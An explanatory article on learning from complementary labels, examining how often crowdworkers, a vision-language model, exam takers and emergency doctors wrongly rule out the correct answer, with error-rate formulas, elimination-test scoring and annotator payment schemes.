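# When annotators wrongly rule out the correct answer

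## Labels that say what an answer is not

Annotators are people, and increasingly AI models, who label items so that a computer program can learn from them or researchers can test a program on them. Most labels give an answer, such as "this photograph shows a ship" or "this patient has pneumonia". An annotator who does not know the answer may still be able to rule one out. For example, a cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may say "this is not a heart disease", which narrows the search. But if the patient does have a heart disease, the cardiologist has ruled out the correct answer, and everyone who relies on the statement will consider only wrong answers.

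Doctors sometimes wrongly rule out the correct diagnosis. The protocol of a Scottish trial of heart scans, *Role of multidetector computed tomography in the diagnosis and management of patients* (2012), notes that chest pain from the heart can be hard to tell from other chest pain, and that hospitals wrongly sent home between 2 and 12 percent of patients in some groups. Some of those discharges may not have followed an explicit judgment of "not the heart", but the figures show how easily trained people can get the question wrong.

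Each item has K possible answers, also called options or classes, exactly one of which is true. An *ordinary label* names the answer that the annotator believes is correct. A *complementary label*, or elimination, names an answer that the annotator believes is wrong. The options left after one or more eliminations form the *candidate set*. A *wrong elimination* names the true answer, so the candidate set no longer contains a correct option. Mai, Lin and Nguyen (2026), in *CAVA*, call such labels "diagonal noise" after their place in a table discussed below. Every other elimination is valid.

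The study of learning from eliminations began with *Learning from Complementary Labels* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2017), which showed how to train a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes, from statements about what each item is not. Researchers have since also used eliminations to estimate an AI system's accuracy without an answer key. They count how often the system's answers avoid the eliminated options and use that to calculate how often it is right.

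### Why anyone collects eliminations

The older reason for collecting such labels, as Ishida and colleagues argued, is that choosing the correct class from a long list is laborious, while choosing one of the many incorrect ones takes little effort. A glance is enough to see that a photograph does not show a truck, to use an example from *CAVA*, but deciding whether a shape in fog is a ship or an aeroplane may take a closer look. Mai, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes*, give the example of a tomato, which anyone can label "not an animal" without deciding whether it is a fruit or a vegetable. Privacy can be another reason. Feng, Kaneko and colleagues (2019), in *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels*, suggest that people asked a very private survey question may find it less of a strain to name some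 answers that are untrue of them than to give the true one.

Ruling out one option takes an annotator less effort than choosing the correct one, but it gives the collector less information. With two options no information is lost, since "not the first" means "the second". With four options one elimination leaves three candidates, and with a hundred it leaves ninety-nine. With K options, it takes K − 1 different valid eliminations of the same item to provide as much information as one correct ordinary label. Mai, Chiang and colleagues report that on a standard collection of images in 100 classes, the usual training methods reach only 5 to 7 percent accuracy, even when a computer generates the eliminations and none of them is wrong. Most work on the subject has therefore used 20 classes or fewer.

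A more recent reason for using these labels is limited expertise. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025), the source of the cardiologist example, addresses questions that span so many fields that no single person can check an AI system's answer. Each specialist can still judge the part in their own field. An oncologist can say that a pattern never occurs in cancer, and an engineer who looks after one component of a large program can say that the bug is not in that component. Eliminations are used here because nobody can supply an ordinary label, rather than to save money. The scheme depends on specialists being right about their own field, and in such a setting hardly anyone can tell when they are wrong.

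### Three ways of collecting them

One way to collect such labels is to show annotators a few options and ask for one that is wrong. Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023) used this method in *CLImage* to build the first collections of eliminations by real people. For each photograph, a program drew four classes at random from the ten or twenty possible, and a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, picked any one that did not fit. Three workers labelled each photograph, each with a new draw of four classes. Workers earned three cents per ten photographs for the two larger collections. The true class is among the four in 40 percent of draws when there are ten classes and in 20 percent when there are twenty. In all other draws, the worker cannot make a wrong elimination. Mai, Chiang and colleagues put much the same question, also with four options, to vision-language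 models, which are AI models that take in both images and text.

A yes-or-no question leaves the annotator less choice. The annotator sees one randomly chosen option and says whether the item belongs to it. A "yes" gives an ordinary label and a "no" gives a complementary one. Ishida and colleagues proposed this for paid online workers. Yin and colleagues adapted it to K experts, each responsible for one option. Each question goes to a randomly chosen expert, who says only whether the answer lies in their field. Feng and colleagues describe a variant in which the annotator sees a random set of options and says whether the true answer is among them, so one "no" eliminates the whole set. Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (2026) explain in *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* that repeating the question with new options also eliminates several options per item.

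The third way comes from examinations. In elimination testing, students strike out every option they believe is wrong, and a student in doubt strikes out fewer. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* (2018) describes the common scoring rule for a question with K options. Each wrong option struck out earns 1/(K − 1) of a point, while striking out the correct answer loses a full point. On a question with five options, a student who strikes out two wrong ones earns half a point. A student who also strikes out the correct answer scores minus a half.

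These procedures differ in how much they let the annotator decide. Someone who answers yes or no doesn't choose which option is shown. A worker who sees four options chooses among them, and a student crossing out options with a pencil decides which ones and how many. People don't make these choices at random, so their habits affect the labels.

### The transition matrix

Researchers record those habits in a *transition matrix*. It has one row for each true answer and one column for each answer that an annotator might eliminate. The entry in a given row and column is the probability that the elimination names the column's answer when the row's answer is true, so each row adds up to 1. For a question with four possible diagnoses, the simplest matrix looks like this:

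| True answer | "Not heart" | "Not lung" | "Not stomach" | "Not muscle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Lung | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Stomach | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Muscle | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The zeros are on the diagonal, where the eliminated answer is the true answer. This matrix shows the field's standard assumption, which goes back to Ishida and colleagues, for K = 4. In general form, the assumption has two parts: an annotator eliminates each of the K − 1 wrong answers with the same probability, 1/(K − 1), and never eliminates the true answer.

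Yu, Liu and colleagues (2017) challenged uniformity early, in *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels*, pointing out that annotators rely on what they know and what stands out. Someone more familiar with monkeys than with prairie dogs will tend to label a meerkat "not a monkey". A handwritten 3 looks less like a 1 than an 8, so annotators are more likely to label it "not a 1". Yu and colleagues therefore let the off-diagonal entries differ, and estimated them using a few items that clearly belong to a known class. The eliminations that Wang, Mai and colleagues later collected supported this. Their workers tended to rule out "airplane" and "automobile", but ruled out animals when the photograph showed a vehicle. In another dataset, they ruled out "pizza" and "torch" more often than less familiar words such as "cardigan" and "alp".

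The other part of the assumption has lasted longer. Yu and colleagues kept the zeros on the diagonal. Wang, Niu and Sugiyama consider uniformity too strong to be realistic and use a looser rule, in which a fixed share of the items outside each class receive that class as a complementary label, and the share may vary by class. Their rule also excludes wrong eliminations, because only items outside the class can receive the label. Mai, Chiang and colleagues give the usual justification, that a complementary label cannot be the true label. This is true by definition if a complementary label is a class to which the item does not belong. But annotators can only report a class to which they believe the item does not belong, and some of those beliefs are false.

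A matrix for real annotators therefore needs numbers on its diagonal. The ones below are invented, for annotators who often confuse heart and lung disease and so hesitate to rule out either when the other is present:

| True answer | "Not heart" | "Not lung" | "Not stomach" | "Not muscle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | **0.06** | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Lung | 0.14 | **0.06** | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Stomach | 0.32 | 0.32 | **0.04** | 0.32 |
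| Muscle | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | **0.04** |

When the patient has a heart disease, 6 percent of the eliminations wrongly rule it out. If the four diagnoses are equally common among the labelled patients, 5 percent of all eliminations are wrong, which is the average of the diagonal. If heart and lung patients make up most of the group, the share of wrong eliminations moves towards 6 percent.

Random assignment of the question, as in the yes-or-no procedure, makes elimination uniform across the wrong options, as long as the experts recognise each of them as wrong equally well. It does not ensure a zero diagonal, which would mean that the correct answer is never eliminated. A cardiologist who is randomly assigned a heart patient's file can still wrongly answer "no". Yin and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be biased or uncertain and that their fields may overlap. Their experiments could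 not show how often this matters, because they generated the eliminations from answers they already knew, so the labels were never wrong.

Estimating the diagonal from data requires knowing the true answers for at least some items. These are called *gold items*, and collectors commonly mix them in with the others to check annotators. Even a well-measured matrix has only one row per class, so each row averages over all the items in that class. A diagonal entry can therefore be modest even when there is a *blind spot*, a kind of item on which an annotator, or a whole group of them, systematically rejects the true answer. For example, an annotator may recognise every textbook heart attack but reject every unusual one.

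### Two error rates

Two rates measure how often annotators are wrong, and they can differ widely. The *elimination error rate*, η, is the share of collected eliminations that name the true answer. The *miss rate*, β, is the chance that an annotator rejects the true answer when asked about it.

In the yes-or-no procedure, η, the share of eliminations that are wrong, depends on the miss rate, the share of correct answers that annotators reject. If annotators judge one randomly chosen option for each of 4,000 four-option questions, about 1,000 of those options will be correct and 3,000 wrong. Assuming no false confirmations, where an annotator says "yes" to a wrong option, the 3,000 wrong options yield 3,000 valid eliminations. With a miss rate of 10 percent, the 1,000 correct options yield 900 ordinary labels and 100 wrong eliminations. So 100 of the 3,100 eliminations are wrong, and η is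 about 3.2 percent.

The general formula follows the same steps. The question concerns the true answer with probability 1/K, and the annotator then rejects it with probability β, so a wrong elimination arises with probability β/K. A valid one arises with probability (K − 1)/K. Dividing the wrong eliminations by all eliminations gives

η = (β/K) / ((K − 1)/K + β/K) = β / (K − 1 + β),

and solving for the miss rate gives β = (K − 1)η / (1 − η).

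Because most questions concern wrong options, the many easy rejections make mistaken ones a small share of the total, and that share shrinks as K grows. The same 10 percent miss rate produces an η of 3.2 percent with four options, 1.1 percent with ten and 0.5 percent with twenty. A low η can therefore accompany a high miss rate. If 3 percent of the eliminations in a ten-option collection are wrong, the annotators rejected the true answer about 28 percent of the time when they judged it.

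An annotator who says "no" to everything has a miss rate of 100 percent, and the formula gives η = 1/K. An annotator who eliminates an option at random has the same error rate, so 1/K serves as the *chance threshold*. Wang, Mai and colleagues observe that random guessing yields wrong ordinary labels at a rate of (K − 1)/K, which is 90 percent with ten classes, whereas random elimination is wrong only 10 percent of the time. An error rate of 10 percent would be respectable for many collections of ordinary labels, but it is no better than chance for eliminations with ten classes.

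False confirmations raise η because they reduce the number of valid eliminations. If the annotators in the example also said "yes" to one wrong option in ten, only 2,700 valid eliminations would remain, along with the 100 wrong ones, and η would rise to 3.6 percent.

The formula does not apply when workers identify one incorrect option out of four, because they are never asked directly about the true answer. The true class appears among the four options in a share 4/K of the draws, and if a worker wrongly rules it out in a share e of those, η equals 4e/K. With ten classes, a worker who makes this mistake in one of every ten such draws produces an η of 4 percent, within the range of roughly 3 to 5 percent that Wang and colleagues measured across their four collections.

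## How often annotators rule out the right answer

For CLImage, Wang and colleagues took photographs from well-known collections whose ordinary labels contain almost no errors, so they could check each class an annotator ruled out against the true answer. Two of the datasets, CLCIFAR10 and CLCIFAR20, contain 50,000 very small photographs each. CLCIFAR10 has ten classes of familiar things, such as "cat" and "truck", while CLCIFAR20 has twenty broader classes, such as "fish", "household furniture" and "large omnivores and herbivores". CLMicroImageNet10 and CLMicroImageNet20 have 500 photographs per class, and their classes were chosen at random from a list of 200 that includes "pizza", "torch" and "bannister".

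The workers saw each photograph enlarged to 200 by 200 pixels, with four randomly drawn options. Wang and colleagues chose four because a longer list would have required much more effort from the workers. They had also hoped to use 100 classes, but training methods failed with that many in early tests, so the study has human error rates only for 10 and 20 classes.

### The error rate when the true class was on offer

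Between 2.8 and 5.2 percent of eliminations ruled out the true class, but most draws did not include the true class, so workers could not have made that mistake. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's figures as η divided by 4/K, excludes those draws.

| Dataset | Classes (K) | Elimination error rate (η) | η for random picking (1/K) | Draws with the true class | Error rate in those draws |
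|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLCIFAR10 | 10 | 3.93% | 10% | 40% | 9.8% |
| CLCIFAR20 | 20 | 2.80% | 5% | 20% | 14% |
| CLMicroImageNet10 | 10 | 5.19% | 10% | 40% | 13% |
| CLMicroImageNet20 | 20 | 3.21% | 5% | 20% | 16% |

When the correct class was among the options, workers ruled it out roughly one time in ten to one time in six. Picking one of four options at random would rule it out one time in four.

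Judged by η, the workers did better with 20 classes than with 10, but by this calculation they did worse in the draws where they could go wrong. The class names may be part of the reason. To avoid a mistake in CLCIFAR20, a worker may have to decide whether an animal counts as a "medium-sized mammal" or a "large omnivore or herbivore", which is harder than telling a cat from a truck.

Wang and colleagues also report that their workers made 60.7 percent fewer errors than a random annotator would in CLCIFAR10, and 44 percent fewer in CLCIFAR20. The same calculation gives 48 percent for CLMicroImageNet10 and 36 percent for CLMicroImageNet20. Other researchers had earlier asked people to name the right class for the CIFAR photographs. Those annotators made about 78 percent fewer errors than random picking would with the ten classes (Wang and colleagues' preprint has 80 percent) and 73 percent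 fewer with the twenty groups.

The margins imply that about 20 percent of the ordinary labels were wrong with ten classes and about 26 percent with twenty, which is five to nine times the error rate for eliminations. Although eliminations were wrong less often, their error rate was closer to what random guessing would produce. Since most random eliminations are right, checking a few answers will rarely reveal that a worker is choosing at random.

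These totals do not show why the workers went wrong. If blind clicking caused every error, about 39 percent of the answers in CLCIFAR10 would have to be blind clicks, and 64 percent in CLMicroImageNet20. Misreading the instructions would need to affect only 10 to 16 percent of answers to produce all the errors. Most labelling jobs ask for the class that fits, and a worker who answers that question out of habit will pick the true class whenever it is offered. Some workers presumably also failed to recognise what a small, blurred photograph showed.

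Workers choosing among four options can avoid the doubtful ones, so the rates in the last column are not miss rates. Someone unsure whether a blurred shape is a ship can rule out "frog" instead. The same workers would probably reject the true class more often if they were asked a yes-or-no question about it. Wang and colleagues considered yes-or-no questions but decided against them, partly because they expected more errors and partly because every "yes" would have added an ordinary label to a dataset meant to hold only eliminations.

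It is unclear how well these findings apply to specialists. The workers judged everyday objects for very little pay. A cardiologist ruling out heart disease knows far more about the subject and has more reason to be careful, which should lower the error rate. But specialists often see hard cases, and a specialist asked to judge a single field cannot switch to a safer option. CLImage has no data on which of these effects is larger.

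### Why a later paper gives different rates

In *CAVA*, Mai, Lin and Nguyen put the error rate at 3.98 percent for CLCIFAR10 and 2.32 percent for CLCIFAR20, where Wang and colleagues have 3.93 and 2.80. The two papers almost certainly counted different labels. Wang and colleagues ran the labelling three times, once for each of the three labels per photograph, and also list the rates separately:

| Dataset | First round | Second round | Third round | Average |
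|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLCIFAR10 | 3.98% | 3.88% | 3.93% | 3.93% |
| CLCIFAR20 | 2.32% | 2.90% | 3.20% | 2.80% |

The figures in *CAVA* match those from the first round in both rows. Wang and colleagues used only the first label of each photograph in their main training experiments, and Mai, Lin and Nguyen presumably did the same.

In CLCIFAR20, the third round of labels had 38 percent more errors than the first, although Wang and colleagues describe the three rounds as consistent. Their description is fair for CLCIFAR10. With 50,000 labels in each round and independent errors, chance would typically produce a difference of about 0.1 percentage points, but the actual difference in CLCIFAR20 was 0.9. In draws that contained the true class, the error rate rose from about 12 to 16 percent. The photographs, instructions and method of drawing options were the same, so the most likely cause is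 a different mix of workers. The η measured on one batch of labels may therefore differ noticeably from the rate in the next.

### Which answers people prefer to eliminate

Workers preferred to rule out familiar words in the larger datasets too, as they did in the ten-class ones. In CLCIFAR20 they favoured "fish", "flowers", "people", "trees", "food containers" and "transportation vehicles". Wang and colleagues attribute this to the names being short, concrete and easy to understand. In CLMicroImageNet20 workers often eliminated "iPod" and "tractor" and seldom "bannister", "American lobster", "snorkel" or "gazelle". Workers need to know what a word means to rule it out, and if they are unsure, they can choose another.

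The preference also depends on what the photograph shows, as with the workers who ruled out animals when they saw a vehicle. People seem to look for an obviously wrong option, and the most obvious one usually comes from a different category. They therefore rarely rule out a class similar to the true one, although a "not dog" label on a photograph of a cat would be more useful than a "not truck" label.

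Wang and colleagues found that, apart from the missing errors, the pattern of eliminations was almost the same in the CLMicroImageNet10 draws that did not include the true class, so these habits are not a by-product of the errors. They also considered removing the true class from every draw, which would prevent wrong eliminations, but rejected the idea as unrealistic. A collector who knew which class to remove would not need the label.

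### Vision-language models as annotators

An AI model made far fewer of these mistakes than paid workers on the same kind of photograph. For a collection called ACLImage, Mai, Chiang and colleagues put the four-option question to LLaVA, an openly available vision-language model. They report that 0.24 percent of its eliminations were wrong with the ten CIFAR classes and 0.89 percent with the twenty broad groups. When the four options included the true class, the model's error rates were about 0.6 and 4.5 percent, compared with 9.8 and 14 percent for the workers. Both the model and the workers had more trouble with the broad groups, where the model's advantage was about threefold, down from sixteenfold with the ten classes.

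The model's choices were also less evenly spread across the labels than the workers' were. A common measure is the imbalance ratio, the number of times annotators chose the most popular label divided by the number of times they chose the least popular. On the ten CIFAR classes, it was about 1.6 for the workers and 3.3 for the model. Mai, Chiang and colleagues suggest that such models fall back on certain "safe" answers.

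Strong preferences for certain labels can make eliminations more informative. Mai, Chiang and colleagues calculated how many bits of information one elimination gives about the true class on average. With ten classes, error-free eliminations spread evenly over the wrong answers gave 0.15 bits each. The workers' labels gave 0.08 and the model's gave 0.30. If an annotator mostly eliminates "truck" for animals and "frog" for vehicles, anyone who knows these habits can use the choice of label as a clue to what the photograph shows. The workers had habits too, but their errors removed more information than their habits added.

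The only rates in these studies for larger sets of classes come from a different procedure. Mai, Chiang and colleagues had a program sort the photographs into as many groups of similar-looking images as there were classes. The program then drew four options at random for each group, and LLaVA chose among those four for every photograph in the group. The error rates were 0.23 percent with ten classes, 0.80 percent with twenty, 0.026 percent with 100 and 0.006 percent with 200. The last two rates are about 13 photographs out of 50,000 and 6 out of 100,000.

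Much of that decline would occur even with random picking, because four options out of 200 include the true class only about 2 percent of the time, and a random pick would be wrong in 0.5 percent of cases. A fairer measure is the error rate as a share of what random picking would produce. LLaVA made about 2 percent as many errors as random picking with ten classes, 16 percent with twenty, 3 percent with 100 and 1 percent with 200. The share was highest with twenty classes, which contain the same photographs as the 100 classes under broader names. LLaVA seems to handle "kangaroo" much better than "large omnivores and herbivores". If so, the wording of the class names affects the error rate more than the number of classes does.

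That reading needs some caution, because one random draw set the options for a whole group of photographs, and an unlucky draw could raise the error rate considerably. When Mai, Chiang and colleagues sorted the same ten-class photographs with four image-analysis programs and kept the same annotating model, the rate ranged from 0.21 to 0.44 percent.

The error rate also depended on the form of the answer. In the main experiment LLaVA replied with the name of a wrong class. When Mai, Chiang and colleagues numbered the options and asked for a number instead, the error rate rose from 0.23 to 0.64 percent with ten classes and from 0.80 to 1.03 percent with twenty. A person would regard the two questions as the same, but the model also had to match a name to a number. With 100 classes the rate fell from 0.026 to 0.014 percent, a difference of about six photographs, and with 200 it rose from 0.006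 to 0.036 percent. LLaVA is small, and old for 2026, so newer models may be less sensitive to such changes. Even so, a collector who rewords the question should measure the error rate again.

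## Overconfidence, blind spots and the decision to eliminate

Annotators are rarely certain that an answer they rule out is wrong. They eliminate it because it seems unlikely enough to be correct, or sometimes without making any judgment at all. When they do judge, they can be wrong about how likely the answer is, or about how unlikely it should be before they eliminate it.

Carelessness, such as random clicks, misread instructions and marks in the wrong column, probably explains some of the crowdworkers' errors in CLImage. Overconfident annotators, by contrast, have a doubt but disregard it. A doctor who thinks "it could be the heart, but I don't believe so" and writes "not the heart" is treating a small probability as zero.

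An annotator with a blind spot feels no doubt when ruling out the correct answer. *How accurate is clinical judgement for acute coronary syndromes?* (2014), a St Emlyn's blog post by the emergency doctor Rick Body, cites research on acute coronary syndrome, the group of emergencies that includes heart attacks. In that research, patients with atypical symptoms were no less likely to have the syndrome than patients with typical ones. A doctor who has learned only the typical symptoms will rule out the syndrome in an atypical case without hesitation.

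Unclear boundaries can lead an annotator to eliminate the correct answer even when they fully understand the item. A blood clot in the lung that strains the heart, for example, could fall into either a heart or a lung specialist's field. Definitions also change. Body mentions an estimate that up to 7 percent of patients discharged from emergency departments have heart damage that doctors would now call a heart attack. For these patients, ruling out a heart attack may have been valid under the old definition but wrong under the new one.

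### When it pays to strike out an option

Examiners have studied this decision since the 1950s. *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (Shah, Zhou and Peres, 2015) cites the psychologist Clyde Coombs's 1953 observation that test takers often feel sure some options are wrong and then guess among the rest. The elimination test that Coombs, Milholland and Womer described in 1956 uses the scoring rule given earlier, multiplied by K − 1. Striking out a wrong option therefore earns one point, and striking out the right one loses K − 1 points. Bond, Bodger and colleagues (2013) used this test with five options in *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias*, so eliminating the right answer lost four points.

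Suppose a student believes that an option has probability p of being true. Striking it out earns one point with probability 1 − p and loses K − 1 points with probability p, so the expected gain is

(1 − p) − (K − 1)p = 1 − Kp.

The gain is positive exactly when p is below 1/K. Because the points for different options add up, the student can decide on each option separately. With four options, the best strategy is to strike out every option with less than a 25 percent chance of being true.

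The cut-off equals the chance threshold, so a student who eliminates options at random neither gains nor loses points on average.

Even a student who follows this strategy perfectly will make many wrong eliminations. If her probabilities for the four options are 60, 20, 15 and 5 percent, she should strike out the last three. If those probabilities are accurate, she will strike out the right answer in 40 percent of such questions, and about 13 percent of her eliminations will be wrong. She is not overconfident, because taking the risk raises her expected score. A collector who wants fewer wrong eliminations needs a larger penalty. If a wrong elimination loses c points, striking out an option raises the expected score when its probability of being correct, p, is below 1/(1 + c), so a penalty of 19 points lowers the cut-off to 5 percent.

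A weak penalty encourages guessing. *More "Oust The Incorrect"* discusses a rule under which striking out the right answer only reduces the score for that question to zero. With four options, a student who knows nothing and strikes out two at random gets two points half the time and zero otherwise, which averages to one point, a third of the maximum.

Some universities use an adapted rule because the original raises average marks compared with ordinary tests that penalise wrong answers. *Assessing engineering students with multiple-choice exams* (De Laet, Vanderoost and colleagues, 2016) describes the version for four options. Striking out one, two or three wrong options earns 1/9, 1/3 or 1 point, and any answer that strikes out the right option loses 1/3 of a point.

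This change removes most of the reward for admitting doubt. Under the adapted rule, the expected score is (Ka − 1)/(K − 1), where a is the average probability of the options the student keeps. That average is highest when the student keeps only the most likely option. For example, a student who gives one option a 60 percent chance and another 40 percent earns 0.33 points by keeping both, but can expect 0.47 by striking out the second. Under the original rule, striking out the second option would lower the expected score by 0.6 points.

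Under the adapted rule, students who care only about their average mark therefore have no reason to show doubt unless they are exactly torn between options, but students who dislike losing points do. De Laet and colleagues simulated such students using prospect theory, a model of choice in which losses can weigh more heavily than gains. More risk-averse simulated students expressed more doubt and had lower expected scores. Two annotators with the same knowledge can therefore have different elimination error rates because one is more willing to gamble.

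### How often students strike out the right answer

De Laet and colleagues also applied the adapted rule in two real exams for first-year engineering students, with four options per question. In electrical networks, 437 students answered 26 questions and struck out the right option in 20.1 percent of their answers. In philosophy, 454 students answered 30 questions and did so in 23.1 percent. If blank answers are left out, the rates are 25 and 24 percent.

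Most students struck out three options at a time, so the elimination error rate, η, is lower. The published breakdown implies that about 9 percent of all the eliminations in each exam named the right answer, compared with 25 percent for random picking. The breakdown also shows how the risk varied with the number of options a student struck out:

| Options struck out | Right answer among them, electrical networks | Right answer among them, philosophy | Random picking |
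|---|---|---|---|
| One | 14% | 10% | 25% |
| Two | 32% | 19% | 50% |
| Three | 25% | 26% | 75% |

The first row is closest to a complementary label. A student who strikes out a single option presumably picks the one that seems most certainly wrong, yet it was the right answer about one time in seven in electrical networks and one time in ten in philosophy. The students found these questions hard, and such answers made up only 2 to 3 percent of the total. Even so, cautious students who ruled out very little had an error rate about half that of random picking.

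An exam of this kind cannot separate students who guessed from those who were sure of something false. *The Effect of Misinformation on Item Discrimination Indices*, a conference paper, describes a 1979 test that tried to do so. For each question, 19 agriculture students gave their best answer, how certain they were, and every option they were certain was wrong. If a student had ruled out the right answer, the researchers recorded "misinformation". They recorded other wrong answers as "ignorance". Collecting these extra responses did not improve how well the questions separated strong students from weak ones, but the researchers considered it worthwhile for deciding what teaching each student needed. The same distinction would help a data collector decide whether to give an annotator a "not sure" button or training.

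Students express doubt when the format allows it. In *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments*, 683 medical students took an elimination exam in one course and, in another, an exam where they chose a single answer and lost marks for errors. Two year groups used the formats in opposite order. With elimination, the share of questions on which students committed to a single answer was about 11 percentage points lower, and the share left blank was about 5 points lower. Average scores did not differ significantly after adjusting for ability and other differences between students. The drop in single answers suggests less guessing, although nobody observed guessing directly.

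Practice may strengthen the effect. In *Use of the coombs elimination procedure in classroom tests*, Bradhard (1986) gave 29 statistics students five tests under the original rule, and guessing appeared to decline further as the course went on. The group was small, but the result suggests that annotators might also need several rounds of scored work before a penalty affects their choices.

Akyol, Key and Krishna (2022), in *Hit or Miss?*, found that women and high-ability students were more risk-averse in the Turkish university entrance exam, although this had little effect on their scores. In the engineering exams, women expressed more doubt than men in electrical networks and less in philosophy. In each exam, the share of answers that struck out the right option differed by no more than a percentage point between women and men.

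Striking out every wrong option is hard work. In *Negatively Marked Elimination-Format Multiple-Choice Questions Are Associated with High Cognitive Load*, Newton, Furby and colleagues (2025) had 64 science students answer questions both by elimination and by choosing the best answer, then rate their mental effort from 1 to 9. Elimination with a penalty for striking out the right answer averaged 7.3, against 4.8 for choosing the best answer. A second group of 50, who faced no penalty, rated elimination at 6.7. Ruling out one obviously wrong option may still be easy, but a collector who asks annotators to rule out all of them and adds a heavy penalty may lose the saving in effort that made eliminations attractive.

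### Doctors who rule out a heart attack

Students are still learning their subject, but the argument for using specialists is about people who have mastered theirs. Emergency doctors offer a partial test of that argument, because they decide every day whether chest pain comes from the heart. *Can emergency physicians 'rule in' and 'rule out' acute myocardial infarction* (2014) covers a study in which doctors recorded their judgment on a five-point scale without knowing the patient's outcome. The study included 458 patients with suspected cardiac chest pain, according to EBSCO's *A Single Negative Cardiac Troponin Level in Conjunction With Electrocardiogram Data*. The doctors gave their ratings before seeing the result of a blood test for troponin, a protein released by damaged heart muscle. Of the patients, 17.7 percent turned out to have had a heart attack.

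The doctors rated only 11 patients "definitely not" acute coronary syndrome. Body reports in a reply to a reader that one of them had a major cardiac event within 30 days. With so few patients, the true error rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 40 percent. Body was surprised that doctors had used the rating at all for patients with suspected heart pain. The doctors still tested these patients, which made him wonder how certain they really were. Only about half of the patients rated "definitely" acute coronary syndrome had a heart attack or a major cardiac event.

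A larger group in Body's results gives a more reliable figure. These patients were rated "probably not" or "definitely not", and their electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, showed no sign of reduced blood flow. His percentages imply that there were 117 of them and that four had a heart attack, an elimination error rate of 3.4 percent. In the whole study, 81 patients had heart attacks, so missing four gives a miss rate of 4.9 percent. Ruling out patients at random would have been wrong 17.7 percent of the time, so the doctors' judgment had value. But their miss rate was well above the level that most emergency doctors consider acceptable, which is under 1 percent according to *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk*.

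Real discharges show a similar pattern. According to the same review, emergency staff miss 2 to 4 percent of patients with acute coronary syndrome, and those patients die at nearly twice the rate of those admitted. Family doctors sometimes do worse. In earlier research, doctors first suspected something non-urgent in 0.7 to 2 percent of chest pain cases in which the patient had acute coronary syndrome, but a Dutch study of 298 patients that included out-of-hours clinics found a missed diagnosis rate of 8.2 percent. *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, a survey of Dutch family doctors, compares their estimates with published rates and shows that they somewhat underestimated how often such mistakes happen.

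Social pressure may add to this optimism. Body describes the embarrassment of referring a patient for suspected heart trouble and later hearing from a colleague that it was only gastritis. A doctor who rules out too much usually doesn't find out as quickly, because the patient goes home. Expert annotators could be similarly tempted to give a confident "no" if their colleagues see every unnecessary "maybe" but nobody sees the missed cases.

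### Are specialists safe in their own field?

None of these studies tests whether specialists can reliably reject answers in their own field, as Yin and colleagues' scheme requires. Emergency doctors are not cardiologists, and they see patients early, often with little information. The chest pain studies are still evidence against assuming a miss rate of zero, because these doctors were making a routine decision within their own work.

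In Body's study, combining doctors' judgment with test results would have made ruling out heart attacks much safer. If doctors had ruled out only patients with a normal electrocardiogram, a normal first troponin test and a rating of "probably not" or "definitely not", they would have missed no heart attacks. This held for junior doctors and experienced consultants. The rule would have covered 106 patients, one of whom had a major cardiac event within 30 days.

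Despite that perfect result, the study was small enough that the true share of heart attacks caught could be as low as 95.6 percent. A reader also objected that the reasoning was partly circular. Body confirmed that the people who made the final diagnoses knew the troponin levels, because the definition of a heart attack requires a change in them. The first blood test was therefore not independent of the diagnosis it was checked against.

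Without such evidence, judgment can be weak even among qualified doctors. *Utility of the History and Physical Examination* reviews a study by Kline and colleagues in which clinicians assessed 840 emergency patients with chest pain or shortness of breath. The researchers had excluded patients with clear signs on the electrocardiogram and those whom the treating doctor thought needed admission. Two-thirds of the assessments came from board-certified physicians. The clinicians would have rated a random patient with acute coronary syndrome as more likely to have it than a random patient without it about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That figure is imprecise because only 23 patients had the syndrome, and the exclusions had left mostly difficult cases. Annotators may face the same kind of selection when collectors send them only the items that others found too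 hard.

Someone who sends a specialist a short written description should therefore not assume that the specialist will be as accurate as when test results are at hand. A better check is to mix in gold items that contain the same kind of information as the rest and measure how often the specialist rejects the correct answer.

### Paying annotators to keep doubtful options

The simplest way to reduce overconfident eliminations is to let annotators answer "not sure". But a worker who earns the same for every reply can then give that answer to every item. Shah and colleagues studied payments that discourage this. Their workers tick every option that could be correct, as in approval voting, where voters may support several candidates. The unticked options are the eliminations, and the bonus depends on the workers' responses to gold items.

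Ideally, workers would tick only the options they think have any chance of being correct, and all of them. Shah and colleagues proved that no payment rule can guarantee this. If ticking an extra option doesn't reduce their pay, workers have no reason to leave out the impossible ones. If it reduces their pay even slightly, they can expect to earn more by ruling out an option whose chance of being correct is small enough.

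They work around this in their main scheme by assuming that a worker gives each option either no chance of being right or more than some minimum chance, say 10 percent. The bonus then shrinks by 10 percent for each option ticked beyond the first, and falls to zero if the worker leaves out the right answer on any gold item. With one gold item and a bonus of a dollar, a worker who ticks three options gets 81 cents if the right answer is among them and nothing otherwise.

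Another scheme in the paper lets the collector choose the cut-off. A worker might receive a dollar for keeping the right answer on a gold item and five cents for every option struck out. Striking out an option earns five cents for certain but loses the dollar with probability p, the chance that the option is correct, so it is worthwhile only when p is below 5 percent. If the payment per option is 1/K of a dollar instead, the cut-off is 1/K, as in Coombs's elimination test.

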